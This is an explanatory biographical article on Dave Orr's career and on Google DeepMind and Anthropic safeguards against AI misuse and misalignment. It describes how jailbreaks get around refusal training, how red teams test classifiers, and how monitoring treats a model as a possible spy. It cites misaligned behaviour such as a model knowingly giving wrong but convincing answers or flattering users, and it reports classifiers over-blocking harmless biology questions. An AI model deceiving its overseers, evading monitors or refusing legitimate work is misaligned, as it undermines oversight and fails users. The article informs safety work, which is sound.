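# Dave Orr: career from Google to head of Safeguards at Anthropic

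## Who is Dave Orr, and what did Orr do before working on AI safety?

Dave Orr, also known as David Orr, leads the Safeguards team at the AI company Anthropic. The team sets usage rules for Anthropic's Claude models, detects and blocks misuse, and acts against abusive accounts. The Information, a technology news site, reported his hiring in the summer of 2025. Before joining Anthropic, Orr spent more than a decade at Google, working first on software that processes human language and then on AI safety at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. He is also a trustee and former chair of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a large American charity.

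The company names and dates before 2012 in the following outline, apart from the foundation seat, come from NFX's *Investing Profile*, Orr's entry in a directory of startup investors. No second source confirms them.

| Years | Position |
| --- | --- |
| 1995–2000 | Senior software engineer, CyberSource |
| 2000–2001 | Director of technology, Startups Inc |
| 2005 | BS in Symbolic Systems, Stanford University |
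| 2005–2008 | Research scientist, Yahoo! |
| 2009 onwards | Trustee, Packard Foundation (chair 2018–2022) |
| 2010–2012 | Co-founder, 13Parsecs |
| 2012–2025 | Google: product manager, later director of engineering for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind |
| 2025 onwards | Head of Safeguards, Anthropic |

A large language model (LLM), such as Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and can then converse, write and answer questions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though researchers disagree about exactly what qualifies.

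Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system against its developer's wishes, for example by getting a chatbot to help build a biological weapon. Misalignment is an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend, even without a malicious user. A classifier is a model that scores text for a given kind of content, so a company can use one to find and stop dangerous conversations. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Orr used most of these terms in a recruiting post soon after he joined Anthropic, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, where he wrote that his team's classifiers check every turn of a conversation with Claude Opus.

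### Education and early jobs

Orr holds a bachelor's degree in Symbolic Systems from Stanford University. The programme combines computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology to study how minds and machines represent and process information. NFX adds "Artificial Intelligence" to the degree's name, which was presumably Orr's concentration.

Stanford Law School's short conference biography, *David Orr*, has the fullest list of his earlier occupations: startup founder, angel investor (a person who puts their own money into young companies), software engineer, internet search researcher, and director of technology for startups. The heading lists him as director of engineering for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, but the text describes him as a product manager at Google, "teaching computers to understand human languages". The text is probably much older than the heading,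 since the Packard Foundation printed almost the same paragraph when it announced Orr as its chair in 2017. The Stanford version adds that Orr has published in linguistics and computer science.

The NFX entry names employers before Google, which neither biography does, and these jobs fit the biographies well. CyberSource, an online payments company, would account for the software engineering, Yahoo! for the search research and 13Parsecs for the startup, while "director of technology for startups" looks like a description of the job at Startups Inc. The entry also lists the same degree and the same job at Google, so this is very likely the same Dave Orr. Its dates are less reliable. It still lists Google as Orr's current employer, so it is out of date, and it has nothing for 2008 to 2010. It also leaves out what 13Parsecs made and what became of it.

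Orr started his first job in 1995 and got his degree in 2005, and his own account supports that order. In a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, he wrote that he went back to finish college as an adult. He said he took every AI class on offer and learned things "still relevant to my work today, 20 years later". He found it easy to be a good student because he was used to a full working week.

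Less information is available about Orr's investing. NFX includes him in its rankings of seed and pre-seed investors, who fund companies at the very start, in fields including robotics, fashion and government technology. It does not list the companies he backed. In another LessWrong comment, Orr said he had co-founded a hedge fund that had traded cryptocurrency for three years, with a trading profit on 1,081 of 1,093 days. He called the crypto trading a hobby. He also said he sat on the investment committee of an endowment, which he did not name.

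### The Packard Foundation

For years, Orr's entire LessWrong profile was "Google AI PM; Foundation board member" (PM means product manager). The foundation is the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, whose officers page describes the trustee David Orr as "currently the Head of Safeguards at Anthropic", which confirms he is the same person.

Orr is a grandson of David and Lucile Packard, who set up the Packard Foundation in 1964 to fund work in science, conservation, reproductive health and the welfare of children and families. He has been a trustee since 2009. The foundation says it made more than $6.4 billion in grants during the 21 years that his mother and predecessor, Susan Packard Orr, was chair. Trustees set policy and strategic direction, approve grants and funding areas, and oversee the investments. Before becoming chair, Orr headed the board's committee on children, families and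 communities, and he also served on the board of a separate charity, the Lucile Packard Foundation for Children's Health.

The Packard Foundation named Orr chair in 2017 but dates his term from 2018 to 2022. During his term, the foundation went through the COVID-19 pandemic, changed presidents and rewrote its statements of mission, vision and values. When he stepped down, Nancy Lindborg, the new president, praised his "visionary leadership" in the announcement of his successor, Jason Burnett. Such tributes are customary and do not distinguish Orr's decisions from the work of the board and staff. He remains a trustee, and the foundation lists no board office for him.

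### Datasets for teaching computers to read

Orr's best-documented work before AI safety dates from 2013 and 2014, when he was a product manager in Google Research. A product manager usually decides what a team should build and for whom, while engineers and scientists do most of the building. Several of the announcements he wrote or co-wrote in those years were about datasets that Google released for free to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language.

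The largest hand-labelled one was the Wikilinks Corpus, which Orr, Subramanya and Pereira announced in *Learning from Big Data* on March 8, 2013. It addresses the problem linguists call disambiguation. A web page that mentions "Mercury" may be about the planet, the god, the element, the car, Freddie Mercury or, by the post's count, one of some 89 other possibilities. People can usually tell which is meant from context without noticing they are doing it, but a program has to learn how from many examples of ambiguous names paired with the right answers.

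Paying people to write down the right answers is slow, so earlier collections were small. The Wikilinks method takes advantage of labels that web authors had already supplied for free:

1. Treat every Wikipedia article as one entity, that is, one particular person, place or thing.
2. Search the web for links that lead to a Wikipedia article.
3. Keep a link only if its visible words closely match the title of the article.
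4. Record those words as a mention of that entity, with the surrounding text as context.

When an author links the word "Mercury" to the article on the planet, a program can use the link to learn which Mercury the sentence is about. The third step removes links on words like "here", from which a program would learn nothing. It must also remove many nicknames and indirect descriptions, so the corpus probably underrepresents some of the harder cases.

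The resulting dataset, Wikilinks, had 40,323,863 mentions of 2,933,659 entities on more than 10 million web pages. The largest earlier collection in the post's comparison, by number of mentions, had 57,357 mentions of 300 entities. Wikilinks had about 700 times as many mentions, but its great advantage was that it covered nearly ten thousand times as many entities. It averaged about 14 mentions per entity, compared with roughly 190 in the older set. Orr and his co-authors pointed out that a researcher could now study only musicians, chefs, or train stations and still have enough examples.

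Google couldn't distribute the web pages themselves because of copyright, so it published an index with the address of each page and the text, target and exact position of each link. Because web pages change, the index also listed the positions of the ten rarest words on each page. If those words had moved, the text had changed since Google processed it. Google's partners were Sameer Singh and Andrew McCallum at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, whose site supplied software to download the pages and rebuild the dataset. The release was partly a response to requests for the data behind an earlier paper on working out when different documents refer to the same entity.

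Google's other releases addressed different parts of the same problem. *50,000 Lessons on How to Read* (Orr, 2013) announced a set of examples for relation extraction, in which a program identifies how two entities in a text are connected, for instance that Jim Henson was married to Jane Henson. Human judges had checked about 10,000 statements about where public figures were born and 40,000 about where they had studied. In July, *11 Billion Clues in 800 Million Documents* (Orr, Subramanya and colleagues, 2013) presented a far larger set of nearly 800 million web pages, in which software had tagged names with their entries in Freebase, a database of people, places and things. No human had supplied these labels, so they were only as accurate as the software, a drawback for anyone who wanted to train a new system on them.

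That December Orr collected the year's releases in one post. Orr (2013), in *Free Language Lessons for Computers*, included several beyond the ones above:

- the edit history of 1.8 million Wikipedia infoboxes, the fact panels beside articles, which lets a program learn that facts such as the capital of Palau can change;
- counts of grammatical fragments from 350 billion words of English-language books;
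- a dictionary that links 175 million strings of text to 7.5 million concepts;
- visual, audio and text features from YouTube videos of games, sorted into 30 categories.

Orr argued there that "data by itself doesn't mean much", and that researchers need labelled data both to train a system and to measure how well it works. The following summer, in *Teaching machines to read between the lines*, Gillick and Orr (2014) added labels for entity salience, meaning how central a person or thing is to an article. They started from 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, 600,000 of which had summaries written by people.

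It is hard to tell how much of this Orr built, because the announcements name their writers, who may not have done the technical work. In a later release, *Google Freebase Annotations of TREC KBA 2014 Stream Corpus, v1 (FAKBA1)*, Dalton, Frank and colleagues (2015) credit four Google researchers with preparing the data and thank Orr among others. Three of those four had co-written the 2013 Freebase announcement with him. Orr most likely helped to choose, organise and publicise the datasets while research scientists made them.

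The work convinced him that language is hard for machines. When a LessWrong user mocked OpenAI for its poor language filters, Orr answered that even sorting text by topic, which is necessary for blocking subjects reliably, was "not all that close to being solved". Language models have improved greatly since then, but in his recruiting post for Anthropic, Orr described telling dangerous content from useful content as a hard modelling task because, for example, legitimate security research can look very much like an attack.

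### Large language models and Google Assistant

According to The Information, Orr led Google's efforts to bring large language models into Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant for phones and home devices. This is the most senior product role anyone has attributed to him, but the evidence is thin. The report, which is about his move to Anthropic, mentions the role in a single clause, without dates, a job title or the name of a feature.

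In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. In *LaMDA is not an LLM*, a LessWrong thread about Lemoine's description of the system, Orr objected: "Blake is not reliable here. I work with LaMDA". He added that he could say little beyond what Google had published, which he thought refuted Lemoine directly. So Orr was working with one of Google's large language models by then, though he did not connect that work to Assistant in the comment.

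If Orr led Google's effort to bring LLMs to Assistant from the start, his part in it probably dates from around mid-2023. In February 2023, Pichai introduced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA and was separate from Assistant, in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023). By that July, Google was exploring "a supercharged Assistant, powered by the latest LLM technology", and part of the team had already started on a version for mobile phones, according to an internal email reported in 9to5Google's *A ‘deeply committed’ Google working on ‘supercharged Assistant’ powered by LLMs* (2023). Google later gave some subscribers with its home devices a public preview of an Assistant that drew its answers from Gemini models. Neither the email nor Google's description of the preview mentions Orr, and there is no public account of which features, if any, reached users while he was in charge.

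## What did Orr do on AI safety at Google DeepMind?

By August 2024, Orr had moved from Google's language products into AI safety. He led Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team with Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah and Allan Dafoe, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the executive sponsor. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described the team as the company's main one for technical work on existential risk, the risk that AI permanently destroys humanity. The same four leaders were still in place in early 2025.

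Orr was director of engineering for AI safety and alignment, which was also the name of the larger organisation, led by Dragan, that included the AGI team. The organisation's other groups worked on safety training for the current Gemini models and on aligning AI with people who hold different values, so Orr may have managed engineers outside the AGI team too. No public source describes his duties or gives the date of his move into safety. If he was still working on Assistant around mid-2023, he moved between then and August 2024.

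### The team and its Frontier Safety Framework

The team had two halves, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment studied how to make future systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of its researchers worked on interpretability, which means finding out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and others worked on ways for people to judge the output of an AI that knows more than they do. Frontier Safety assessed whether Google's newest models could help someone cause a catastrophe, and prepared Google for models that could. No source assigns Orr to one half, although his slides and his later job at Anthropic both deal mainly with Frontier Safety's subjects.

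Frontier Safety's main project was the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding protections when they reach certain thresholds, called "critical capability levels". For biological weapons, Google sets the threshold at the point where a model's help would give an attacker a serious advantage. It then tests its models for the relevant skills, and a model well below the threshold needs no special protections. As a model gets close, Google prepares security measures to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and deployment measures to stop users of the released model from using the dangerous skill.

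The framework resembles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it has to cover many products across Google instead of one chatbot and one service for programmers. Shah and colleagues were proud that their "small team led the Google-wide strategy in this space". Orr shares the credit as one of that team's leaders, but there is no public account of what he personally contributed to the framework.

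Critics pointed out that the first version contained no commitments, so Google had described a procedure without binding itself to follow it. The team agreed, but replied that the science was at an early stage, that best practice would have to change, and that what mattered was "whether the work is actually done". It cited its tests of Gemini 1.5 as evidence, which it thought sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. That answer is fair for a model that passed, but less reassuring for one that fails just as a competitor is about to launch, because a company without commitments can then decide to go ahead anyway.

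Google has since strengthened the framework. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), version 2 set out much more clearly which protections Google should have at each level of danger, and made Google DeepMind the first company with a section on misalignment in such a policy. The nonprofit research groups Apollo and Redwood Research advised on that section, as Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) noted in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. Their post appeared in April 2025, so version 2 dates from Orr's time at the company. Version 3 added harmful manipulation as a risk, and version 3.1 added lower thresholds, with lighter obligations, for less severe risks.

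Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, was blunter about commitments than the first framework had been. If a model were reaching a critical capability level and Google lacked the right protections, "then we would not be launching", she said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She added that Google's models had not reached that point. Her statement about launches is close to what the critics had wanted, though Google could abandon a statement made in an interview more easily than a written rule.

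### Slides for the National Academies

The website of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, has a set of slides by Orr titled *Dangerous Capabilities in Frontier AI Models*. The event and date are unknown. Orr gave his Google email address on the first slide and cited a survey of AI researchers that he labelled 2023, so he probably made the slides between 2023 and his departure from Google in 2025. They have no speaker's notes, only headings and a few short explanations.

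Orr divided the risks into three types: misuse by a malicious user, "deliberate planning" by an AI that intends to cause harm, and mistakes, in which an action has an unforeseen side effect. One slide links to an article in *Science* about Canadian researchers who rebuilt an extinct poxvirus for $100,000 with DNA ordered by mail.

His procedure for testing models has three steps:

1. Teach models to perform dangerous tasks.
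2. Measure how well they do.
3. Trigger protections when they get close to a dangerous level.

There are also three protections: a company can restrict access to a few trusted people, train the model to treat some information as too dangerous to disclose, and monitor for bad behaviour everywhere it deploys the model. Orr's final slide lists four areas of concern: chemical, radiological, biological and nuclear weapons; autonomous models; superhuman persuasion; and cybersecurity.

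The slide just before that list contains only the words "Open source is good". This is a little surprising after the slides on protections, since a company that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who uses the model or watch what they do with it. The slides don't show how Orr weighed the benefits of openness against that loss of control.

### The 2025 plan for AGI safety

In April 2025 the team and its colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan of more than 100 pages for preventing severe harm from AGI. Orr is 25th of its 30 authors and is not among the 23 marked as "core contributor". He is in a group of six at the end that also includes Legg, Dafoe and Dragan, so he most likely signed as one of the team's leaders. The paper has no statement of who did what, so it is good evidence of an approach Orr put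 his name to, but not of what he wrote or thought up.

Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" to mean an incident large enough to do significant damage to humanity as a whole. For most technologies, they favour releasing a product in stages and fixing problems as they appear. That doesn't work if the first accident could be a catastrophe, so developers have to prepare on incomplete evidence, and some of their preparations will prove useless or excessive. The plan covers AI up to roughly the level of the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later.

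Shah and colleagues base the plan on four main assumptions about how AI will develop. First, current methods have no obvious ceiling at human ability, so people will eventually need AI's help to supervise AI. Second, powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so protections have to fit today's training methods and be ready at short notice. Third, AI may automate AI research and speed up its own development, which would leave people far less time to notice problems and respond. Fourth, AI's general abilities will grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort.

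The continuity assumption matters most here, because regular tests give a warning only if a dangerous ability develops gradually enough to show up in them. Progress can be very fast and still be continuous, since Shah and colleagues measure jumps against computing power and research effort instead of calendar time. But fast progress would make the plan harder to carry out. Tests and protections take time to prepare, and testing every three months is much riskier if models improve as much in that time as they once did in two years.

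The paper groups risks by their cause, much as Orr's slides do, but it has four groups where he had three.

| Risk area in the paper | Example from the paper | Closest type in Orr's slides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure | Misuse |
| Misalignment | An AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Deliberate planning |
| Mistakes | An AI running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance | Mistakes |
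| Structural risks | People gradually lose control as AI systems take on more political and economic decisions | None |

Among the shared categories, Orr's deliberate planning and Shah and colleagues' misalignment differ most. Orr's slide describes an AI that chooses actions "with the intent to cause harm". Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment whenever its cause lies in the model or its training and the developer would not approve of it. Their examples include two that require no plan or intention: a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user seems to believe, and a lending system that has learned a bias against minority applicants.

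The paper also discusses persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons, three of the areas on Orr's last slide, as kinds of misuse. Orr grouped chemical, radiological, biological and nuclear weapons together, whereas Shah and colleagues consider biological weapons the most worrying, because attack is much easier than defence, diseases spread, and the barrier to entry is relatively low.

The rest of the paper is mostly about misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most catastrophic mistakes, and they think structural risks often need new norms or institutions that an AI company can't create alone.

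### How the plan against misuse works

The plan begins with threat modelling. A developer works out who might want to cause a disaster, how they would do it, and how much more a model would help them than the tools they already have. The result is a threshold, such as the ability to help an amateur build a more harmful biological weapon. That threshold is hard to turn into a test because someone has to decide which weapons count and how much extra help is enough to matter.

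Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could give real help with serious harm. Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a biological weapon, so testers use substitutes. They may give the model multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen, let it attempt tasks such as hacking a computer, or measure how far a person gets through a difficult task with its help. A low score is evidence that the model lacks the ability.

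A low score can also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. A model may refuse to give an answer it knows, and someone who stole its weights could cheaply train the refusals away. Better tools can also reveal skills that a simple test misses. Glazunov and Brand, whose work the paper cites, raised scores on one cybersecurity benchmark up to 20-fold, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. This helps explain why a tester would train a model to do dangerous things, the first step in Orr's slides. Shah and colleagues admit that there is no clear point at which to stop, since another trick will always raise the score. Because developers can't test all the time, they set an alarm somewhat below the real threshold.

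If a model clearly lacks the dangerous ability, the developer can release it without special protections. In early 2025, Shah and colleagues thought the evidence still pointed that way for existing models. Once a model has the ability, they want several layers of protection, because they don't trust any single one:

- Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. This training can be shallow, with most of its effect on the first few words of an answer, and jailbreaks often get around it.
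- They try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Researchers dispute whether any current method truly does this or merely makes the knowledge harder to reach.
- They monitor conversations, with cheap automatic checks on everything and slower, more capable checks on the doubtful cases. Stricter monitoring catches more attackers but also blocks more innocent users.
- They restrict the riskiest abilities to people they have vetted, much as banks verify the identity of their customers.
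- They protect the weights from theft, since a thief could remove most of the other protections.

The paper includes all three protections from Orr's slides. It also suggests using AI to strengthen society's defences before attackers can exploit the technology, for instance by finding and repairing weaknesses in the software that runs power stations.

The case for layered defenses is strongest for jailbreaks. Over a decade, researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on making image-recognition systems resist deliberately misleading pictures, yet an attacker with full access to such a system can still fool it easily. Shah and colleagues see no guarantee that language models will be easier to defend. An attacker who has to get past the model's training, a classifier and an identity check has a harder job, provided the same trick doesn't defeat all of them.

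A developer tests its defences by appointing a red team, people who play the part of attackers. The team picks an assumption that the defence depends on and tries to prove it wrong. For example, it might test the assumption that the classifiers will notice questions about a particular step in making a biological weapon. Real attackers may spend far more time than the testers can, so the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the defences or a weakened version of them. Ideally, its members did not build the protections, since people tend to overlook flaws in their own work.

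The last step is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough for a particular use. It is also the least developed step. A red team can show how hard it is to extract a dangerous answer, but researchers don't yet know how to turn that into an estimate of overall risk, so the decision to release a model still depends heavily on judgement. The plan also protects the public much less if only one company follows it, because an attacker can switch to a competitor's less secure model. Shah and colleagues accept this, and call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work.

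### Misalignment, and what became of the plan

Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, with AI systems helping people to judge its work, for example through debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. The second is to limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, as if it were an employee who might be a spy, on the assumption that the training has failed. The first defence was far from ready. In 2024 Shah and colleagues had reported that weak AI judges did no better with a debate than without one on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The team suspected the judges were the problem, since the debaters' arguments seemed quite good.

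In July 2026, about a year after Orr left for Anthropic, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the paper "remains the best place to read our overarching vision" and that it had been very useful for organising the team's work. Both men co-wrote the paper, so they are not neutral, but Google had by then put parts of its plan against misuse into practice. The team had helped add probes to Google's production Gemini systems. Probes are small detectors that take little compute and read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Shah and Farquhar credited the Frontier Safety Framework with getting Google to start on such protections well before it needed them. The team had also changed parts of its approach. It now worked on the alignment of current Gemini models, which it had previously avoided because it considered them a poor guide to future risks. It changed its mind because it had come to expect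 that the AI systems that speed up AI research would be much like current models.

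## What does Orr's job at Anthropic involve?

No public source lists Orr's duties as head of Safeguards, and recruiting is the only part of the job he has done publicly. Much more information is available about what his team does.

### The move from Google DeepMind

Orr probably joined Anthropic in July or August 2025. The Information's report of his hiring most likely dates from August, because it mentions users' complaints about GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. Orr wrote in his recruiting post, online by September 10, that he had joined "a few weeks ago". He succeeded Vinay Rao, who had left in April to become chief technology officer of ROOST, a nonprofit that develops online safety tools. There is no public account of who ran the team in between.

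The Information described Orr's new job as leading "Anthropic's safety work", which is too broad. Anthropic also has an Alignment Science team, which works on misalignment, and Orr mentions it separately from his own team in his post.

Orr explained why he joined Anthropic in the comments under *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. He was worried about the effects of more powerful AI and "couldn't pass up the chance to help". He had worked on similar problems at DeepMind, so much of the attraction was Anthropic itself, where he hoped to "help drive the safety agenda". When commenters questioned whether preventing misuse was the best use of a safety researcher's time, he answered that good protections at one company can push others to improve, as Anthropic's work had influenced him at DeepMind. He was a new manager trying to hire, which gave him reason to be positive,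 and he admitted there could be "some honeymoon effect". He praised the company's openness with its staff and complained only about his commute.

He still had the job in September 2026, when Orr's LessWrong profile began "Anthropic Safeguards lead; formerly GDM safety work" (GDM is Google DeepMind).

### What the Safeguards team does

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, published on August 12, 2025, is the fullest description of the team's work. Orr arrived at about that time, so most of the work it describes must predate him.

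Safeguards writes the Usage Policy, the rules for what people may do with Claude. To find gaps in the rules, the team asks outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety to test the model with difficult prompts. During the 2024 US election, for example, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that directed people with election questions to a reliable source.

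Other teams train Claude, but Safeguards discusses with them how the model should behave and reports problems for them to fix. Safeguards doesn't always want Claude to refuse. For example, it worked with ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support, to study how Claude should respond to people who talk about harming themselves, because ending the conversation may leave them worse off.

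Before Anthropic releases a model, Safeguards tests whether it follows the Usage Policy, whether it treats people and political views evenly, and whether it could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grades. Before the launch of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the team found in testing that spammers could benefit from it, and built new ways to detect spam and to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

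Once a model is public, classifiers check conversations for violations as they happen. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a few cases, stop the answer. It can also warn the user or close the account. Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. One request for a political post is usually harmless, but thousands from the same account might be part of an influence campaign. To find such patterns, the team uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then examines the summaries together. Its investigators also watch social media and hacker forums for signs of planned abuse.

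Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, work on biological and conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Such reports show that the team catches some serious misuse, but not how much it misses. Investigations also take a lot of human work. Anthropic (2026) aims in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, to have a system by January 1, 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.

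### The Responsible Scaling Policy and ASL-3

Anthropic's strictest protections against misuse come from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The policy originally required Anthropic to strengthen its protections when a model reached certain dangerous abilities. One such set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), combines security measures that make the model's weights harder to steal with deployment measures that make the released model harder to misuse.

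ASL-3 protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first activated them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before Orr joined. He took them over, and he wrote his recruiting post partly to find people to improve them.

On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) still has the plan for the deployment half that it published in October 2024. The plan has four layers:

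1. Access controls set the protections according to who is using the model. Anthropic can relax them for a vetted partner with a beneficial purpose.
2. Fast classifiers check the user's prompt and Claude's answer during the conversation.
3. Slower classifiers examine the exchange afterwards, when nobody is waiting for a reply. A cheap model can scan everything and send anything suspicious to a better one.
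4. A rapid-response process looks for new jailbreaks and retrains the classifiers against them.

The reasoning is much the same as in DeepMind's plan against misuse. Anthropic says it will keep the protections at least this rigorous but can't promise how effective they will be against future attackers, who will adapt.

The policy around ASL-3 has changed a great deal since Orr arrived. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the danger from its models. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI welcomed the extra transparency but pointed out that it still depends largely on Anthropic's own reporting. They thought it better for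 a company to be honest about its limits than to retain promises it won't keep, but worried that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. No source connects Orr with the drafting of any version.

### How the classifiers work

The classifiers are usually smaller than the model they protect. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content is allowed. (This is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.) Anthropic produces training examples based on the rules, trains the classifier on them, and tests it on harmless requests, dangerous requests and jailbreak attempts. A classifier that checks answers updates its score as Claude writes, so it can step in before the answer is complete. Orr's team also uses probes on the model's internal activity.

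The hard part is deciding where to draw the line, in biology as much as in cybersecurity. Scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Orr wrote that his team has to combine the prompt, the answer, signals from the account "and anything else that we can think of", since the words of a request often don't show whether it is dangerous.

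A second difficulty is that dangerous requests are rare, so even a very accurate classifier can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a day, 100 of them dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Suppose also that a second, slower check keeps 95% of the dangerous conversations it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones.

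| Assumed example | Dangerous | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 90 | about 100 |

After the first check, only about 0.9% of flagged conversations are dangerous (95 ÷ (95 + 10,000)). A company that blocked all of them would interrupt about 10,000 innocent users a day to stop 95 dangerous conversations. After the second check, nearly half of the flagged conversations are dangerous, but about ten dangerous ones are missed instead of five. The calculation assumes that the second check doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. If it did, it would help much less.

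### Two classifiers in practice

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for a classifier that looks for conversations about building nuclear weapons. It developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year testing Claude, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written so that the company could use it without seeing classified information. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. They tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts to avoid giving the government users' conversations.

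The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These are good results, but they are weak evidence of how often it would raise false alarms in real use. Its only errors were missed dangerous prompts, so the figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas in real traffic any conversation about nuclear technology is rare. The test also had few harmless prompts. If there were 500 prompts in total, for instance, only about 135 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless nuclear conversations would have about an even chance of making no mistakes on them.

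When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some real users who were only discussing current affairs. Hierarchical summarisation then cleared them, much as the second check does in the example above. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running, which is some evidence that it works on deliberate attempts outside the original test.

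Cautious safeguards can make a model less useful, as they did in biology. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5, because the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, which gave worse answers. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new classifier that reduced the number of questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

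Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, such as questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. If the new version still catches nearly everything dangerous, at least four in five of the earlier blocks stopped questions that Anthropic now considers acceptable. The evidence for that condition is weaker, because the company says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Fable 5 also remained unsuitable for professional biologists, since it still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic has since introduced a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive access to some of its other models.

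Reducing false alarms is only an improvement if it doesn't let attackers through, so Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. In 2026 it compared its automated red-teaming system with outsiders who had competed to jailbreak its biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic found that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of classifiers, and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the contests took weeks or months. It should help the team find weaknesses sooner, although contest entrants may not be the toughest opponents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

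### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Some of the research behind these protections came from a separate group, the Safeguards Research Team, led by Mrinank Sharma. The team developed defences such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and studied new kinds of jailbreak, according to *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team*. Sharma resigned in February 2026, warning that the "world is in peril" and that advances in AI were part of the reason.

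Sharma also criticised Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quoted him saying that the safety team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most", and reported that bioterrorism was among his concerns. The complaint is serious because he had led research on the company's defences, but the quoted remarks don't identify a decision that Anthropic got wrong or a person who applied the pressure. Semafor doesn't mention Orr, and no source establishes whether Sharma reported to him.

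### Eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, Anthropic disclosed a serious failure in the protections themselves. For eleven months, its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where people employed by outside companies talk to Claude and rate its answers to help train it. Constantin (2026) set out the details on August 15 in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

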